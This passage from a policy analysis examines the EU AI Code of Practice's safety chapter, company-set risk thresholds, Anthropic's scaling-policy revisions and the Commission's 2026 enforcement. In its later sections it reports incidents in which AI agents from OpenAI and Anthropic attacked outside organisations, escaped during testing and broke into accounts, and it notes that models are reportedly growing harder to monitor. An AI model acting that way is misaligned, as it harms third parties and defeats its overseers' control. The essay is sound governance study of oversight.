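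The companies did better on disclosure requirements. According to IAPP, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that public transparency elements had been removed at the last minute. They also said that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted. Ten days before the Code was published, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) had raised the older complaint that a few American companies had privileged access to the process. Campos pointed out that whistleblower protection survived three drafts but largely disappeared from the last. He guessed, without evidence, that a big company had pushed for this.

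### The complaint that the chapter exceeds the Act

Meta, by contrast, objected that the Code went too far. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said it contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported, and Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* quotes him calling it "over-reach". Neither report identifies a safety measure that he thought went too far. Meta had taken this position for months. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential Meta lobby paper that called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The chairs then removed that draft's performance indicators and its common scale for tiers, but Meta still refused to sign.

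*AI Act* (2025), a statement that the technology lobby group CCIA Europe published the day the Code came out, called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gave external evaluations as its example. The complaint has some basis, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models and test them adversarially but doesn't require them to hire outsiders.

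That doesn't prove over-reach, however. The legislators wanted codes to contain specific measures, so a code that only repeated Article 55 would have been useless. A measure is better judged by whether it is a reasonable way to carry out the Act's duties, and testing by people with no stake in the launch date clearly is. The Code also excuses signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. Refusing to sign doesn't fully free Meta from the measures it dislikes, since the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's.

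Corporate lawyers complained of too little detail. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's note for clients, says the drafters "stripped back" the detail on risk assessment frameworks and relied more on general principles, which left a lack of clarity. Both criticisms are fair, but they apply to different parts of the text. The chapter is precise about procedure, such as deadlines, documents and who does the testing, but vague about how safe or secure a model has to be. That combination suits a company with a large compliance department fairly well.

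ALLAI also thinks the chapter goes beyond the Act, but for a reason Meta would not share. It argues that the Act never contemplated "acceptable" systemic risks, and that by introducing them the Code created a category of dangerous but approved models.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

ALLAI holds that all systemic risks are inherently unacceptable. It cannot see when, other than for commercial reasons, it would be acceptable to release a model that has been shown to be able to ease the development of CBRN weapons. Taken literally, this position would ban the models the Act sets out to regulate. The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which no safeguard reduces to zero. ALLAI's CBRN example also leaves out safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 although it could not rule out that the model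 had such an ability, and the release is defensible only if the safeguards worked.

ALLAI's narrower claim, that commercial actors should not set the level, is much stronger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* argues that harm to public safety is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company, so the company has less reason than a regulator to avoid it and less legitimacy to decide for others. The paper concludes that regulators should ideally define the thresholds, and that companies should at least do so if regulators don't.

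Many specialists are uncomfortable with self-regulation in general. *Governing rapid technological change (2025)*, which surveyed experts over several rounds, found strong disagreement with the idea that EU policy should keep relying on it. One participant wrote that "competition and market dynamics make self-regulation wholly unsuitable". The statement they were judging covered technical standards and conformity assessments as well as codes of practice, so the result doesn't show what they thought of this chapter in particular. The drafters also did not invent the approach. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* argues that the AI Act as a whole puts unusually strong weight on self-regulation compared with earlier EU rules, and that providers keep significant discretion even with these self-regulatory mechanisms in place.

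Aviation is the usual example of the alternative. Catastrophic failures there are those that prevent continued safe flight and landing, and Papadatos notes that the American limit of less than one per billion flight hours equals one in about 114,155 years of continuous flight. For a fleet that flies 30 million hours a year in total, the limit means no more than one such failure in about 33 years. The manufacturer still does most of the analysis but cannot choose the limit, whereas a signatory to the Code does the analysis, chooses the limit and explains both.

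A figure like that would be hard to use for AI at present. Chatbots have no obvious unit of use comparable to flight hours, and the risk estimates are far too rough. As an example of the kind of estimate he hopes to see, Campos imagined a company putting the odds that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people at between 1 and 10 percent. If a regulator had set the limit at 3 percent, nobody could tell whether the model met it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges this difficulty, and its case for thresholds in regulation depends on how reliable risk estimates can become.

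But a regulator could set a limit without a number by defining one tier for all companies in words, for instance that no model may give novices significant help with a biological weapon unless its safeguards have survived a specified kind of attack. The third draft contained partial examples of this sort, which the chairs declined to endorse. So the uncertainty of the estimates explains why the Code has no equivalent of the aviation figure, but not why the drafters chose to let each company set its own limit. Papadatos, who broadly supports the Code, conceded that common thresholds would give more consistency.

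Defenders of the Code can point out that signatories have to justify their limits to the AI Office in the Framework, and the result again in each Model Report. This requirement probably rules out the most careless limits. ALLAI overlooked the Model Report when it wrote that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment, although its own summary of the chapter describes it.

The justification is a better check on a company's reasoning than on its limit, because the chapter never defines "acceptable". Suppose a company showed, with excellent methods, that its model created a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that would kill a thousand people, and declared this acceptable. The expected toll would be 50 deaths a year. The AI Office would surely object, but the chapter sets no figure that the company would have exceeded, so the Office would have to argue that the tiers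 were not "appropriate" or that the company had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires.

A company would describe its risk as low, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that was true and whether the risk was low enough to accept. The easiest test is to compare the company's Framework with the others, which only the AI Office can do in full. This would catch a company far out of line with its competitors, but not a limit that all of them had set too loosely. This is the most likely way for industry practice to determine how much risk is acceptable, without anyone having decided that it should.

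Outsiders can do little to correct the level of risk a signatory accepts. CSET, which otherwise praised the chapter, regretted that signatories publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. Anyone can look up the limit on acceptable risk in aviation, but a European might find nothing about the chance of disaster a signatory considers acceptable.

CSET defends self-chosen limits mainly on the grounds that companies must set them in advance, so they can't adjust them when a launch approaches. But a company can still reword its Framework later. Campos pointed out that shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered the best-placed insiders. He suspected that the company had found the protection harder to build than expected, as well as changing its view of the danger. He preferred that a company change a commitment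 rather than break it, but he wanted it to state the real reason. A changelog sent to the AI Office helps only if the company is candid in it.

### Whether the standard rises or falls

Since the signing, developers have been revising their practices partly together, through the Frontier Model Forum and the Signatory Taskforce. The Code encourages this, and one recital recommends that signatories share evaluation methods. The law firm Paul, Weiss suggested that the Commission may be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on what frameworks should contain.

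*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a rough idea of what such a consensus could achieve by scoring an imaginary company that combines the best existing practice on every component. This company would score 48 percent on turning a risk tolerance into thresholds and safeguards, against 34 percent for the best real company. It would score 23 percent on setting the tolerance, against 22 percent. Companies can therefore learn a good deal from each other about how to apply a limit but almost nothing about how to choose one, because none of them does it well. Better ways of choosing limits would have to come from outside researchers or a regulator.

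Campos was optimistic that researchers outside the companies could influence their practices. Before the Code, a researcher with a better method had to persuade a company to adopt it voluntarily. Now the AI Office can treat the method as state of the art, and he thought it could be asking companies to use it within 8 to 12 months. He expected the Code to raise the best companies' standards more than the worst companies', the reverse of what people usually expect from regulation. He thought the worst would do the minimum they could get away with and that the EU alone would struggle to stop them.

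His rough guess was that companies would have to meet about three-quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. The public evidence from that time is mixed. OpenAI's May 2026 summary covered most of the chapter's headings but had no tiers for manipulation and no forecasts.

The standard can also fall. Best practice is whatever providers accept "at any given point in time", and the definition does not stop them from accepting less next year. If several developers followed Anthropic in weakening their promises to pause, a firm promise would no longer be accepted practice. The chapter's text would still name the four risks, provide for outside evaluators, and allow a signatory to proceed only when it has found the risk acceptable. A shared decline would be hardest to challenge on the tiers, the safety margins and the strength of the safeguards, where the chapter calls for "appropriate" measures,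 because each company could truthfully point to the others.

The AI Office could resist more easily if it had its own view of the state of the art. In their statement, the chairs warned that it seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI development, because its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and nobody was assigned to do it. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit, a review of the chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, and continuous guidance between reviews. Two years is a long time in this field, so the guidance matters most. If the AI Office published, for example, its own account of what a state-of-the-art test for biological risk involves, a company could no longer defend a weaker test by showing that its competitors use it too.

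## What holds a signatory to its framework

A developer can change its own scaling policy whenever its leaders agree, and it doesn't have to explain the change to anyone outside the company. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), five of them that year. A signatory to the Code can revise its Framework just as often, but it must explain each change to the AI Office, and the new text must still meet the Code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that break the AI Act.

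### Relaxing a rule after missing it

In October 2024, a year after its first policy took effect, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the policy. It reported finishing its latest round of tests three days after the three-month interval ran out. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer the policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. A new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer.

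Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes, but it loosened its rules after failing to meet them and judging for itself how much that mattered. Outsiders knew about this only because Anthropic disclosed it.

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires a yearly review like this and a changelog. A signatory in Anthropic's position could still have lengthened the interval, because the Code lets companies choose when to run their lighter tests as long as they give reasons. It could not have dropped the buffer without replacing it with another safety margin. The updated Framework would also have had to be state of the art, which is hard to claim after a series of revisions that only weaken the rules.

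A weaker rule can take effect before any regulator has read it. The AI Office sees the list of lapses only if it asks, so it might learn that a company had doubled a testing interval but not that the company had just failed to test within the old one. Anthropic was more open on this point in its voluntary practice, publishing the lapses and the new rules together.

### Version 3.0 beside Measure 4.2

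Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, narrowed that commitment by dropping the pledge to pause for lack of adequate safeguards when Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors.

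Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had sketched for later models. It cited RAND, which describes its own highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

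Anthropic therefore split its policy into the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Its Risk Reports must address any gap between its own measures and its recommendations, and in some circumstances outside reviewers must examine the reports with few or no redactions.

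Measure 4.2 of the Code, under which a signatory proceeds with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, has no exception for competition. The two rules give the same answer in most situations:

| Situation | RSP version 3.0 | Measure 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Anthropic may go ahead | The signatory may go ahead |
| The safeguards fall short and Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic holds back | The signatory holds back until the risk is acceptable |
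| The safeguards fall short and a rival is close behind or ahead | Anthropic may go ahead, and its Risk Report has to address the gap | The signatory holds back until the risk is acceptable |

Anthropic expects the last situation, since it wrote the new policy for a world in which several companies are closely matched and governments do little. A signatory that wanted to go ahead in that situation would have to change its finding about the risk, and it could try to do so without making the model any safer.

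A signatory could argue that its model adds little to a danger that a rival has already created. Suppose the rival's unprotected model has raised the expected number of successful attacks with some weapon from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, and the signatory's model, with the same abilities, would raise it only to 0.31. If the rival then uses the signatory's model to justify its next release, each company can justify new releases by citing the other's, and the total risk keeps rising. The Code lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it does not forbid this argument, though the AI Office can answer that such a criterion is not appropriate.

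The signatory could also redefine the tier its model had reached and explain the change in its changelog, or it could leave the Code. If it left, it would still have to show the AI Office how it complied with Article 55, soon after abandoning a commitment that had constrained it.

Version 3.0 of the RSP does not force Anthropic to break the Code, because it permits releases but does not require them. Version 3.1, published in April, states explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The separate Framework that the AI Office holds may also be stricter than the RSP. The announcement of version 3.0 does not discuss how the new policy fits with Measure 4.2.

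The change still matters inside the company. Anthropic had hoped the RSP would be a "forcing function" that made a growing organisation treat safeguards as conditions for a launch, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against biological misuse. When a rival is close, that pressure now has to come from the legal document. Later versions have strengthened some internal checks. Version 3.2 lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. But version 3.4, in effect since July, still includes the appendix on commitments related to competitors.

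In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave a blunt version of the Code's rule in an interview reported by the German news agency dpa (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). She said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she allowed that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing.

### The talks over Claude Mythos Preview

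The Commission first had to deal with a model of this kind in April 2026, before it could enforce the rules. Anthropic had judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. The News International's *EU in high stakes talks with Anthropic to address cybersecurity concerns* reported that the Commission's spokesman cited Anthropic's signature of the Code in the talks that followed.

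At that point Anthropic could have declined to discuss the model. According to Pisonero Hernández in the news service Agence Europe, Virkkunen said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" only in August. Anthropic still offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Neither side has announced a formal outcome of the talks.

A legal commentary published on Mondaq, a site that collects articles by law firms, argued that the restricted release was just what the guidance on systemic risk suggests, with staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse, and no publication of the model's weights. The release does match the guidance, and restricting a model is also one of the steps listed in Measure 4.2, but this doesn't show that the Code caused the decision. Anthropic said it restricted the model to limit misuse and give defenders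 time to adapt, and it would have had those reasons without signing the Code.

The episode is evidence against the harshest reading of version 3.0. Within two months of dropping its pledge, Anthropic kept its most capable model from the general public, though no rule required it to. However, a limited release to chosen partners sets a company back less than a pause does, and in April Anthropic appeared to be ahead of its rivals in this field. It has not yet publicly faced a choice between holding back a model and losing ground to them.

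### What the Commission can do now

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to produce its documentation and any further information needed to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can then ask the provider to take corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

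According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedural regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 covers the technical means by which providers must give access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and the steps towards a fine. A company can see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings.

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes EUR 500 million, as it does for every large developer. The Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which favours companies that grow very fast. If a developer's turnover rose from EUR 10 billion to EUR 40 billion in a year, the maximum fine during the second year would be EUR 300 million, or 0.75 percent of that year's turnover. Losing the European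 market for a flagship model would hurt such a company much more than the fine.

The Act contains no fine for breaking a Framework as such. The Commission would have to find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act itself, which for the safety chapter usually means Article 55. The Framework would be useful evidence because the signatory has stated in it, in advance, which safeguards it needs to keep a risk acceptable. If it then releases a model without them, it has to explain why its own judgement was wrong, which is harder than arguing with a regulator about what "adequate" means. A signatory that relaxes its Framework first is better protected, but the AI Office keeps the earlier version and the reasons for the change on file.

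Dishonesty is easier to punish than a weak safeguard because the Commission can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers without determining how safe its model is. A company that conceals a lapse when the AI Office asks about it therefore risks a penalty for the concealment as well as for the lapse.

If a provider offers, in talks with the AI Office, to take measures against a systemic risk, the Act also lets the Commission make the offer binding by decision and close the matter. The provider can't then rewrite the commitment by issuing a new version of its framework. This is the closest the Act comes to a pause pledge that a provider couldn't later drop on its own, though the provider has to offer it.

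All of this depends on the AI Office finding out that something is wrong. It receives the companies' own reports, and has opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on the models, who have a legal right to complain about a provider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the Act's scientific panel can also issue an alert about a model, and the Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or request measures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's authors, is on the panel, so he can now help trigger the Code's enforcement.

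Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees do this work, according to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's article. They must read the documents of the companies they supervise and may have to repeat the companies' tests, though the companies' engineers know the models far better than the staff do.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, quoting Virkkunen and placing them in the same week. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with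 the EU, is also better placed to have seen the letters.

He reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU enforcement, a simple request is usually distinct from one made by formal decision. According to the law firm's note, a company whose AI system is supervised by the AI Office need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer. For model providers, according to the same note, all requests are legally binding and ignoring one can lead to a fine. Euractiv instead reports that companies must answer, but that the Commission has to send a further request before it can fine them for not responding.

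These accounts suggest that the August letters were formal requests of the milder type, under which companies could be punished at once for false answers but for silence only after another step. But the dpa report says that several Chinese companies received binding demands. They may have received the stricter type, or the agency may have used "binding" loosely. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied, so the distinction had little practical effect on the safety questions.

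The requests came in two groups. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules, mostly because they had not published the required summaries of their training data. The other group, which went to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models, including against theft by people or by an AI system;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
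- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

These are among the parts of the Code that went furthest beyond company practice in 2025. The requests do not seem to have covered risk tiers or model release decisions, where signatories have the most discretion.

Signatories to the Code were also sent the Commission's questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, which suggests that regular contact mattered more than signing. She did not name the recipients in August, but told dpa on 9 October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, whose agents had attacked outside organisations during tests that summer.

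Five days later she told a conference in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews said that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

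The October news was mainly that two recipients of the August letters had been named, though some coverage treated it as a new step. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office had sent the requests on the advice of the scientific panel, which met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin were the same as those in the August letters. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes her speech and also reports that she told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

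On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents themselves. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since.

Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the rules require, but that the Commission still did not have a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This exposes a limit of the Code's reporting deadlines. They start only when a signatory learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents badly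 has less to report than one that monitors them closely.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Signatories are already supposed to report such developments, so the question suggests that the AI Office was not satisfied with what the companies had volunteered.

Virkkunen also told the Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Only the Code requires that, and she may have been simplifying for the press. But if the AI Office reads the Act this way, a company that refused to sign the Code, such as Meta, will find it hard to argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

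As of late November 2026, the Commission had announced no finding against either company. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that a formal investigation could follow. Uuk reports that three civil society organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell have signed an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter's signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. That criticism applies to Frameworks as much as to incident reports. So far the AI Office has relied on putting questions to the companies it supervises.

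### Models that stay inside the company

The summer's incidents happened during testing, before the companies had put the models involved on the EU market, so it is uncertain whether the Act applied. Measure 4.2 covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, but according to the Commission, the Code adds no duties beyond those in the Act. If the Act doesn't cover a model, the Commission can't fine a signatory for what it does with that model.

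Henry Papadatos reads the Act as covering only models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "never envisaged" agents escaping during a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent breaks out.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted part of this. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

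Scannell's reading fits the wording better, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and a break-out is not a supply. The Commission's reading is more faithful to the exemption's purpose, which is to protect research that stays in the laboratory, not experiments that damage somebody else's systems. Article 55 also gives the Commission some textual support, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Scannell could reply that this means the development of models that reach the market, and a court might agree.

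The Commission has narrower arguments that don't depend on the comparison with a virus. Its guidelines treat a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, the provider's duties already applied. If the provider later releases the escaped model, the AI Office can ask about everything that happened during its development, and the provider would find it hard to leave the escape out of the Model Report.

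Recital 97 of the Act also limits the exemption for internal use. A provider's own model used for purely internal processes is exempt only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model does much of the engineering on the products it sells might fail the first condition, and one whose AI agents broke into other people's accounts might fail the second. Recitals guide interpretation but are not themselves rules, so a court would have to settle this too.

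The dispute affects when the Commission could use its new powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. On Scannell's reading, it would have no basis for doing so while the model was still in testing, whereas the official's reading would require it to wait for an escape that did harm in Europe.

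On either view, the Commission therefore has little authority over a model that a developer uses only for its own research and that never escapes. The main written restraint on such a model is the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic can rewrite its policy alone, and the policy contains no promise to pause when a rival is close.
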